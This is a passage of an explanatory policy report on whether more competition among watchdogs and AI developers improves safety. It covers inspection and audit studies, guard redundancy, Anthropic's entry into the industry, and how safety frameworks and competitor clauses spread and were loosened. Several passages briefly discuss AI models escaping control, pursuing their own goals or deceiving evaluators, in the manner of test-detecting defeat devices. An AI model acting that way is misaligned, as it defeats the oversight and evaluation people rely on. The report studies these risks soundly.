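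A higher pass rate in areas with more stations doesn't by itself prove cheating, because those areas differ from others in many ways and nobody retested the cars. Two other patterns make cheating the likely explanation. Some stations test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, so they can't lose customers to a neighbour. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. Competition also had no significant effect on pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to shop around.

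Bennett and colleagues found further evidence by comparing cars tested under different rules. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the car's stored fault codes, but this also resets indicators that return to normal only after more driving. The rules allowed two reset indicators on cars from 1996 to 2000 and only one on later cars, which made later cars harder to pass dishonestly. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and barely affected that of the newer ones. Age may explain part of this gap, since older cars fail more often and so give dishonest stations more faults to hide. Still, the result suggests that making a test hard to manipulate can remove much of the harm from competition between inspectors.

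Leniency persisted despite state oversight. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, at least one per station. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 that year.

With no competitor nearby, a station in its first year had a pass rate about one percentage point lower than an established station's. But its pass rate rose about four times as much with each additional competitor, so by these estimates new stations became the more lenient group once they had five competitors. New stations had few regular customers, and 40% of them closed within a year. If AI evaluators compete for business, a new one that badly needs its first contracts may be under the most pressure to please clients.

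### A third credit rating agency

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower usually pays for the rating, but investors rely on it. Moody's and S&P dominated the business for decades, and lawmakers and regulators repeatedly called for more competition. Then a third agency, Fitch, grew into a serious competitor.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, examined the two older agencies' ratings as Fitch gained market share. The ratings went up, but they matched the interest rates that investors demanded less closely and became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. Safer borrowers could explain the higher ratings, but not why the ratings became less informative.

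However, Fitch did not gain its share at random. If it grew fastest in industries where ratings were already rising for another reason, the higher ratings would look like an effect of competition. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examines the corporate bond market to address this problem. It compares two hypotheses, that competition inflates ratings and that agencies protect their reputations by refusing to inflate them.

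The effect of competition also seems to depend on who the newcomer is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers government ratings from 2000 to 2016. S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. DBRS itself appeared to rate leniently to win business, so the older agencies did not simply copy it. Stronger regulatory pressure also weakened the tendency to inflate ratings for market share. Together, the rating studies give weaker support than the New York data to the claim that competition corrupts watchdogs.

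### Auditors whom factories could not choose

Who pays a rating agency may matter more than how many agencies there are. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

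Duflo and colleagues tested the effect of changing such incentives in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting factories must submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. Factories hired and paid their own auditors. As safeguards, the rules already barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports. But factories that reported a payment had paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

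The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and ran for two years, 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed 233 factories in a reformed system and left the other 240 in the old one. The reform had several parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not replace it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
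- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges recheck some factories in the old system, without using the results to reward or punish anyone. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these factories within the legal limit, but the rechecks found 59% over it. Auditors had reported 73% of particle readings at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the rechecks fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limits.

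The reform reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both systems at the same time reported higher pollution in the reformed one, so changed incentives explain the drop better than a different selection of auditors does. Some false reporting probably continued, since auditors in the reformed system still put 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

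Average pollution from the factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings, and the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from honest reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the factories in the study.

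Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, a factory could bribe even a well-paid auditor. If factories still chose their auditors, rechecks would be a weak deterrent, because auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. Random assignment also fails if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements. An AI policy that copied only one part, such as a common fund for evaluators, might therefore achieve much less than the Gujarat changes did.

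The researchers also tested more frequent government inspections, and *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives preliminary results. Extra visits by the regulator's retired staff raised the average from two inspections a year to four. Factories received more citations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no effect. Duflo and colleagues suggest that an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty. Better incentives for auditors, by contrast, clearly reduced pollution without more audits.

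### Nuclear plants and carmakers under competition

From the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition. Price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies, which sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety, and the federal nuclear regulator commissioned Bier, Joosten and colleagues to identify the possible consequences.

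Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in several safety measures at reactors that utilities sold with changes at the other reactors. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected all reactors alike. Safety improved after the sales, and the sold reactors also generated more electricity. Hausman was more cautious in a summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, writing that safety had not worsened and may have improved.

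She suggests that managers in a competitive market have an interest in avoiding safety incidents. A reactor that shuts down after an incident has no electricity to sell, so the precautions that keep it running also protect its income. But the sales brought new owners and managers as well as market prices, so competition may not fully explain the result. Meltdowns are also too rare to compare between groups of plants, so a study like this has to rely on lesser events. It can show that competition didn't make ordinary operation less safe, but it is less informative about the worst accidents.

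Among carmakers, by contrast, fiercer competition was associated with more cheating on emissions, according to a study described in Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*. The study combined data on cars' actual emissions with the carmaker's market share and the number of similar models a buyer could choose instead. Volkswagen had installed devices that detected when a car was probably being tested and changed how it ran.

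A nuclear plant's owner loses money when a reactor has an incident, but exhaust fumes mostly harm people who neither made nor bought the car. A driver gains little from a cleaner engine and can't measure its emissions, so a carmaker that cheats loses few customers unless someone exposes it.

Customers may not pay much even for their own safety. A popular example is that only 2% of Ford buyers in the 1950s paid $27 extra for seat belts. This is weak evidence because the figure comes from secondary accounts, not Ford's sales records. Even if it is right, it may show only that people disliked seat belts, which many Americans didn't wear for years after new cars had to have them. It doesn't show that buyers ignore safety in general, and carmakers now advertise it. But if demand can be so low for something that protects the buyer, a developer can't count on customers to pay for preventing harm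 to strangers.

### When more guards provide less security

Engineers often add spare parts so that a system keeps working if one part fails. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, experts used similar reasoning to call for more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could reduce security, because people affect one another in ways that spare parts may not.

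One danger of adding backups is that any one of them could fail in a way that disables the whole system. A second engine helps an aircraft if the first one stops, but each added engine could also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Similarly, an added guard could secretly work for the attackers. Guards may also make less effort if they expect their colleagues to respond. And people who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid, which offsets some of the added safety.

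Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on how strong these effects are. In Sagan's example of guards relying on one another, a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each extra guard lowers every guard's own chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn changed the assumption so that each extra guard instead multiplies everyone's chance by 0.85 or 0.95. The following figures, calculated from those assumptions, give the chance that at least one guard succeeds:

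| Guards | Each loses 15 points per extra guard | Each keeps 85% per extra guard | Each keeps 95% per extra guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a second guard helps and each one after that does harm. Under Bunn's mildest version, more guards keep helping until almost no risk remains. Bunn thought a collapse to zero at six guards was implausible because many sites employ large guard forces. He also noted that no public data showed which curve was right.

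More guards can also make each one more effective. Some American guards said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned, but a stronger force might stay and fight. A larger force can require two people to be present for critical tasks, so it is harder for one traitor to cause a disaster. But Bunn also found some support for Sagan's worry. Interviews and other evidence suggested that the hurried expansion after 2001 had left guards at some plants overtired and had weakened background checks and training.

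Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* uses a computer simulation to model Sagan's three mechanisms. In the simulation, security fell when hiring outpaced the capacity to vet and supervise recruits, because more of them could be infiltrators. It fell further when guards relied on one another. Greater risk-taking did not reduce security by itself but left the system more exposed to infiltrators. The simulation tests whether Sagan's argument is consistent, but it can't show how often real guard forces behave this way.

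AI evaluators could all miss the same problem because they all rely on the developer's documents. A developer might also release a model sooner because several outside teams have examined it, even if each team assumed that another had checked the hardest question. Giving each team its own access to the model and naming a team to check each risk would reduce both problems. Bunn proposed using mock attacks to learn how the number of guards affects performance, and developers could plant known flaws in a model and vary how many teams look for them.

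### Which conditions carry over to frontier AI

When the party under inspection chooses and pays its inspector, extra inspectors give it more chances to find a lenient one. The Gujarat reform took away that choice and made it risky for auditors to be lenient. More watchdogs would probably help if someone independent assigned, paid and rechecked them, but none of these studies tested adding watchdogs to such a system.

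The Gujarat system would be difficult to copy for frontier AI. The researchers had 42 audit firms available in the first year, whereas OpenAI's November 2026 agreements covered four evaluators. Choosing at random from such a short list gives little independence if the developer approved everyone on it.

Rechecking is also harder for AI evaluations. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same chimney with the same kind of instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. Nobody has an equally accepted way to measure how likely an AI model is to escape control, so two honest evaluators can reach different answers. A bonus for accuracy could then reward evaluators for agreeing with whoever does the recheck. It would be easier to verify simple facts, such as which version of a model an evaluator tested, for how long and with which safeguards switched off.

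The nuclear result probably applies best to faults that drive away an AI developer's customers, much as a shutdown reduces a reactor owner's income. But reactor owners all sold the same electricity, and none could win the whole market by finishing a new design first. AI developers may be racing to do that, and a catastrophe would mostly harm outsiders. Their most serious risks are therefore more like car exhaust than reactor shutdowns, except that inspectors can measure exhaust every day, while a catastrophe may come with no measurable warning.

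## Anthropic's entry as a test of the case for another rival

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020, and seven of them founded Anthropic in 2021. Their team had led the training of GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable language model. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Amodei said the group had realised early that models would keep improving as developers spent more on computing power and data. They did not think OpenAI's leaders were taking the consequences seriously enough.

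He described the years since then as almost a "side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic hire each other's staff, compete for the same customers and copy each other's ideas, which the two sides of a real experiment would not do. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without Anthropic, so any estimate of Anthropic's effect relies on indirect evidence.

### Why a safety company would build frontier models

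Anthropic explained its strategy in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It argued that large models differ from small ones in ways that can appear suddenly, and that the worst dangers may arise only in models with close to human abilities. Some safety methods, such as having AI models debate each other so that a person can judge the answer, work only with large models. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will probably have to come from large models too. Anthropic concluded that safety research needed an organisation that could work with frontier models and put safety first.

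Anthropic acknowledged that this could backfire by speeding up development of the technology it feared. As a precaution, it generally did not publish research that would make models more capable. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it.

The other part of the argument is that Anthropic can influence its rivals. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* includes "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among the company's values. In a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei said that adopting a good practice attracts recruits and makes Anthropic look responsible. He said rivals then copy the practice because they admire it or don't want to look irresponsible, so Anthropic loses its advantage and has to find something new. He also said he encouraged new hires to tell the companies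 they had turned down why they chose Anthropic.

### The research Anthropic added

The Future of Life Institute has counted developers' publications since 2023 that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from AI. It excludes research on capabilities and on invented facts. The count extends a list that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman kept until July 2025:

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
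|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The institute found no such publications from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Anthropic, the youngest of the five companies in the table, produced more than a third of the total. But its example did not lead to steady growth elsewhere. Between 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's output rose by nine papers while the other four companies' total fell by eight. Those four published 16 papers in the first five months of 2026, which suggests a recovery.

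A newer count gives a different ranking. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used an AI model to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026, and classified 2,328 as safety research. Of these, 107 had at least one author from Google DeepMind, 74 had one from OpenAI and 51 had one from Anthropic. The count probably understates Anthropic's contribution, because it starts two years before Anthropic existed and leaves out research that a developer publishes only on its own website. It also treats a paper with one Anthropic author the same as a paper that Anthropic led.

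The conference figures also show that much safety research now comes from elsewhere. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a safety organisation or funder that the project tracked, compared with 150 of the 954 papers it could check in 2026. Anthropic's 51 papers are about 2% of the safety papers since 2019, though some may have mattered far more than average.

*How much of AI labs' research is safety?* analysed 86 posts on Anthropic's website from 2021 to 2025 and found that safety's share was falling, while the share at OpenAI was rising. Anthropic may still have published more safety papers each year, because the share could have fallen if its product teams started posting more.

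Some of this research would have happened anyway. Members of Anthropic's team had studied the inner workings of image-recognition models before they founded the company, and they brought that research with them. But OpenAI might have supported it less, given how it treated its Superalignment team. Jan Leike resigned from that team in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. His move is good evidence that a rival can keep safety research going when another developer neglects it.

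### What rivals copied

Amodei's main example of the race to the top is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which internal computations produce a model's answers. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, had helped start the field, and he and others at OpenAI published work on image-recognition models in 2020. Anthropic then applied the approach to language models. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company funded this work for four years even though it had no commercial value.

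In October 2023 Anthropic published a method for separating a small language model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. In May 2024 it did the same with a much larger Claude model. One pattern of activity represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers strengthened it, Claude mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. OpenAI published a similar analysis of GPT-4 in June 2024, and Google DeepMind released tools for studying its Gemma models this way in July.

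The dates fit Amodei's account but do not prove it. Other researchers had published a closely related method in September 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic. OpenAI's analysis of GPT-4 also came so soon after Anthropic's work on the larger Claude model that it must already have been under way. Anthropic probably drew attention and talented people to the field, but rivals had other sources for the method and have since made their own choices about it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it would stop trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and look for more practical uses.

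Amodei gave training on written principles as another example of rivals adopting a good practice. In December 2022 Anthropic described a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model writes two answers to a question and an AI model judges which one better follows a written list of principles. Further training then uses these judgements. OpenAI published its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, 17 months later, in May 2024. Amodei added that the Model Spec contained ideas Anthropic could learn from.

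But Google DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow written rules, in September 2022, three months before Anthropic's paper. Sparrow's developers relied on people to judge whether an answer broke a rule, and Anthropic's main innovation was to have AI do much of that judging. Rivals also had a commercial reason to copy this, because it reduces the human feedback needed for training. They might well have adopted it even if nobody had cared about looking responsible.

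Safety frameworks, which Anthropic was the first to publish, are probably a stronger case. But Dubach's *Two Anthropics* (2026) warns that rivals may have written similar ones because they faced the same pressure from regulators. Dubach suggests comparing how fast safety practices and capabilities spread. By that test, the race to the top has been slow. Amodei has estimated that the leading American developers are only a few months apart in capability, but OpenAI took more than a year to publish a counterpart to Anthropic's written principles.

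### What the extra competition cost

Amodei says Anthropic delayed the first Claude by roughly six months, partly to avoid setting off a race to release chatbots. OpenAI then set off that race by releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic's restraint delayed the race very little, because it could not stop a competitor with a similar model from releasing its own. In March 2023, Anthropic explained that it had begun to offer Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. At that point, it could still present itself as following the leaders.

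That description no longer fits. Kahn (2025), a *Fortune* profile of Amodei, called Anthropic one of the leading rivals to OpenAI and Google. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a June documentary, Amodei said Anthropic had recently passed every other AI company in revenue and valuation. The Future of Life Institute, which gives Anthropic its highest safety grade, also describes it as "arguably" the leading driver of the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

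The institute's main reasons are Anthropic's emphasis on using AI to build better AI, and Claude Mythos Preview, the model it announced in spring 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the evaluator METR found the model could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR could measure. A forum analysis, *Over eight months of progress in two*, argued that Mythos Preview represented more than eight months of normal progress in two. If Anthropic advanced the frontier that much, its rivals had to work faster to catch up.

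Anthropic's products may also speed up rivals directly. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools make engineers about 1.6 times as fast but speed up overall AI progress by only 15 to 20%, because research also depends on chips and data. That is about two extra months of progress per year. The paper also suggests that many Google DeepMind employees may be using Anthropic's models. But OpenAI and Google make similar tools, so most of this effect would probably exist without Anthropic.

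Anthropic may try to limit how much it accelerates its rivals. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discusses an internal Anthropic model that scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. He suggests that Anthropic might have held the model back because releasing it could accelerate others, though he gives other possible reasons. Anthropic can still use such a model to speed up its own work while keeping it from rivals.

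Anthropic's success changes the argument for its existence. Safety researchers need models close to the frontier, but they do not need their employer to have the best model or the highest revenue. However, Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that a pause by the leader holds back the frontier itself, so a pause by Anthropic would now achieve more than it could have in 2022, when the company was small. With rivals only a few months behind, though, Anthropic could not pause for long without losing the lead that made the pause useful.

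### The argument for staying out of the race

Some critics think the founders could have done more good as independent researchers, evaluators or advocates for regulation. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's 2023 essay, Matuschak objected that the essay hardly discussed incentives. Founders, investors and employees would all gain from going faster, and the essay did not explain why they would resist, or why other developers would take notice of Anthropic's safety research. Amodei's later account of reputation and recruitment better explains why other developers would take notice than why people at Anthropic would resist going faster.

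Critics can also question whether safety research needs a company that builds frontier models. Most safety papers at the large conferences now come from researchers with no link to the organisations that the conference count tracks. Anthropic itself planned to study deception by training it into small models that were too weak to do harm. Outsiders can download and examine models that DeepSeek and Alibaba release.

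In 2021, however, outsiders had far fewer options, because nobody had released a model as capable as GPT-3 whose internals researchers could study. Outsiders still cannot freely study the most advanced models, because Anthropic and OpenAI give their deepest access only to a few testing partners. So the research argument was stronger when Anthropic began, but it still has some force.

Another objection concerns why such companies are founded. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all worried about what would happen if someone else built powerful AI first. In Polborn's race model, developers who dread a rival's victory have a stronger reason to take risks. People who start a company because they distrust the leading developers may therefore find it hardest to slow down, even if their distrust is justified.

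Anthropic replies that others would have built powerful AI without it, and that it has repeatedly accepted commercial losses for its principles. Besides delaying Claude early on, it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract. That refusal is better evidence of commitment than a published list of values, although reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised some of Anthropic's military work. Amodei also told TIME, in *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*, that the dangers of AI are an "empirical question", which Anthropic can answer only by building and studying powerful systems.

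Anthropic also argues that its position helps it influence laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that other developers had come to support policies Anthropic had backed for years. He called for compulsory outside testing of powerful models and for a government power to block dangerous releases. This partly concedes that setting an example is not enough, although in 2024 he had already named regulation as a necessary part of the race to the top. An independent group could have campaigned for the same rules, but lawmakers may find it harder to dismiss a request for regulation from a company that would have to obey it.

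On this evidence, Anthropic's entry probably did more good than harm in its first two years, when it contributed research and its models were not the most advanced. Both its contribution and its pressure on rivals have grown since then, and there is no reliable way to work out the net effect.

### Other companies that joined

Elon Musk had warned for years that AI could endanger humanity before he founded xAI in 2023. Yet the Future of Life Institute found no safety publications by the company, no grants or mentoring for outside researchers and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. It also found that xAI's framework did not connect dangerous test results to decisions about releasing a model. xAI became a well-funded competitor with very little visible safety work, so a founder's fears are a poor guide to what a new developer will do.

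Meta had been doing AI research for a decade when it set up its superintelligence group in 2025 and used very large pay offers to recruit from rivals. Its record since then is mixed. Meta published only one safety paper in 2025 but three in the first five months of 2026, and it gave outside evaluators several versions of its Muse Spark model before release. But its recruiting made scarce researchers more expensive for everyone, including those hiring for safety work.

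DeepSeek had a different effect. Amodei said it was the first Chinese company to match the American leaders' engineering innovations, and that this worried him. DeepSeek has published no research that the institute counts as safety, but it makes such research easier for others. It lets anyone download its models and has released versions saved partway through training, which outside researchers can use to study how a model's behaviour develops. However, anyone who downloads a model can also try to remove its safeguards.

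Safe Superintelligence comes closest of any developer to avoiding the commercial race. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, founded it with two partners in 2024 and said that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. This plan removes the pressure to rush out products, but it also gives customers nothing to compare and rivals few practices to copy. The company still faced competition for staff, and in 2025 Meta hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross. Although Safe Superintelligence is the entrant most explicitly devoted to safety, it is one of the hardest for outsiders to assess because the institute's index concentrates on companies that have released leading models and does not grade it.

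## Safety frameworks that spread between rivals and were then loosened

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Safety frameworks are the easiest to trace of the practices that rivals may have copied from Anthropic, because developers publish dated versions. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Most leading developers now have one, but several have weakened theirs, often citing what their rivals do.

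### One threshold and its safeguards

In a safety framework, a developer sets thresholds, which are abilities that would make a model dangerous without protection, and promises certain safeguards once a model reaches one. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July includes a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

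If a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic applies a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The most visible are classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also vets the users it exempts from the classifiers, pays outsiders who find ways around them, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

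Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), from the London nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that Anthropic was still working out whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold. The framework probably increased safety effort in this case. Holden Karnofsky, who led a later rewrite of the policy, has emphasised how much work the protections took, and Anthropic counts the pressure to have them ready as one of the policy's successes.

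On 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced these protections, Anthropic narrowed the security standard they had to meet so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was many people using an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the filters was more likely to lead to this than a theft. The argument is reasonable, but the episode shows that a developer can change its own standard shortly before having to meet it.

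### Who spread the idea

OpenAI credits METR, a nonprofit watchdog that evaluates AI models, with first proposing responsible scaling policies. OpenAI published its own version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023, three months after Anthropic's. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that others had already published such policies and encouraged the rest of the industry to do the same. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

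At a summit in Seoul that same month, governments got sixteen companies to promise to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each published a first framework in February 2025. By October of that year, ten of the sixteen had published one, as had Magic, Nvidia and Shanghai AI Lab.

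The dates suggest that imitation explains the early adopters better than the later ones. OpenAI acted before any government deadline and acknowledged its rivals' example, whereas Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published only when their Seoul promise came due. Lawmakers have since made frameworks harder to abandon. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. According to Fortune (2026), the EU has required frontier developers to have such a policy since August 2025. Anthropic's example may therefore have had its largest effect through regulators, who could also compel developers that did not care about looking responsible.

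### The exception spread too

A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them. Anthropic's 2023 policy contained a narrow one, for an "extreme emergency" in which a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened it to apply whenever another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act if it used the clause.

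OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with frameworks in October 2025 compared their models with those of competitors, explicitly or implicitly:

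| Developer | Version | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | may lower security if a model's abilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models" |
| Meta | February 2025 | a threat counts as critical only if it "would not occur without this particular model" |
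| Microsoft | February 2025 | considers what a model adds "over and above currently available tools and information" |
| Amazon | February 2025 | looks for help "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" |

These clauses differ in strength. OpenAI's has the most conditions. The company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Microsoft and Amazon mention other tools only as part of judging how dangerous a model is, which need not lead to weaker safeguards. Google DeepMind removed its broadest wording in September 2025 but kept the sentence on security.

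### Does matching a careless rival add risk?

The case for these clauses relies on marginal risk, the danger a model adds compared with some baseline. Suppose a rival already offers a model that will help someone make a biological weapon. A terrorist whom a careful developer turns away can use the rival's model instead, so the careful developer pays for safeguards that protect nobody.

Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitive, but argue that for deliberate misuse it holds only if the terrorist knows that the more dangerous model exists and can easily switch to it. The two models also have to be no more useful together than one alone. Someone planning an attack may know only the most famous chatbot, or may use one model for the biology and another for the engineering. In either case, a second unguarded model adds danger even though the first is already available.

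The argument works even less well for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of users. In an invented example, a careless rival's chatbot seriously harms one in every million of its 10 million users, or ten people. If a developer with 500 million users lowers its safeguards to the same standard, it harms 500 more. Each developer also adds its own risk of losing control of a model. If each unguarded model has an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2% with two models and nearly 10% with ten. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might make one another more dangerous.

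A developer also has to judge correctly how capable its rival's model is and how well the rival's safeguards work, and many of those safeguards are invisible from outside. Anthropic had trouble telling whether even its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. A developer that wants to release a model also has a motive to conclude that its competitor is careless. Joint testing, which OpenAI and Anthropic tried in 2025, can help, but only between rivals that agree to it.

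Even correct judgements could lower standards across the industry, because one careless developer can give all the others permission to relax theirs. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would only limit the fall. If safeguards could be scored out of 100 and a rival dropped from 80 to 40, OpenAI could drop to 41 and still keep its promise. Standards can also slip in small steps. If ten developers each make a change that raises total risk by a seemingly small 2%, the total rises by about 22%.

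European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require new systems to be at least as safe as the state of the art, whereas a competitor clause lets the least careful developer set the standard.

The argument is strongest when applied to the security of a model's weights. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing a guarded one. The EU's code of practice appears to let developers compare their security with that of downloadable models, though Williams and colleagues found it unclear whether developers may make the same comparison for other safeguards. Even this exception should rarely help the leading developers, since no downloadable model matches theirs while they are ahead.

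### What became of the promise to pause

Competitor clauses cover what a developer does after a rival has been careless. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and rewrote its policy on the assumption that rivals might be careless. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, which implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, removed that commitment.

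The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to keep ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. It had also planned to protect more capable models against theft by states, but now only recommends this for the industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

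Anthropic now promises to delay development only for "highly capable" models, and only in two situations. The threshold for "highly capable" is very high, such as being able to replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead.
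- **Every competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them.

Neither promise is likely to bind Anthropic in today's industry. One depends on showing that no rival is close, which would be hard with American rivals only a few months behind. The other, to match careful competitors, is less likely to apply as the number of competitors grows, because a single careless one cancels it. If each competitor independently had an 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all of them were careful would be 64% with two competitors and 33% with five.

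Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, though not necessarily to delay a model to do so. Williams and Freund welcomed the promise as support for a race to the top. The promise lets rivals raise Anthropic's standards, but only where the cost to Anthropic is fairly low.

The rewrite also set a much higher threshold in place of one that Anthropic was close to reaching. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but wrote that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. If a model could do so, the old policy required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had already begun to publish reports on that risk, which partly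 makes up for the change.

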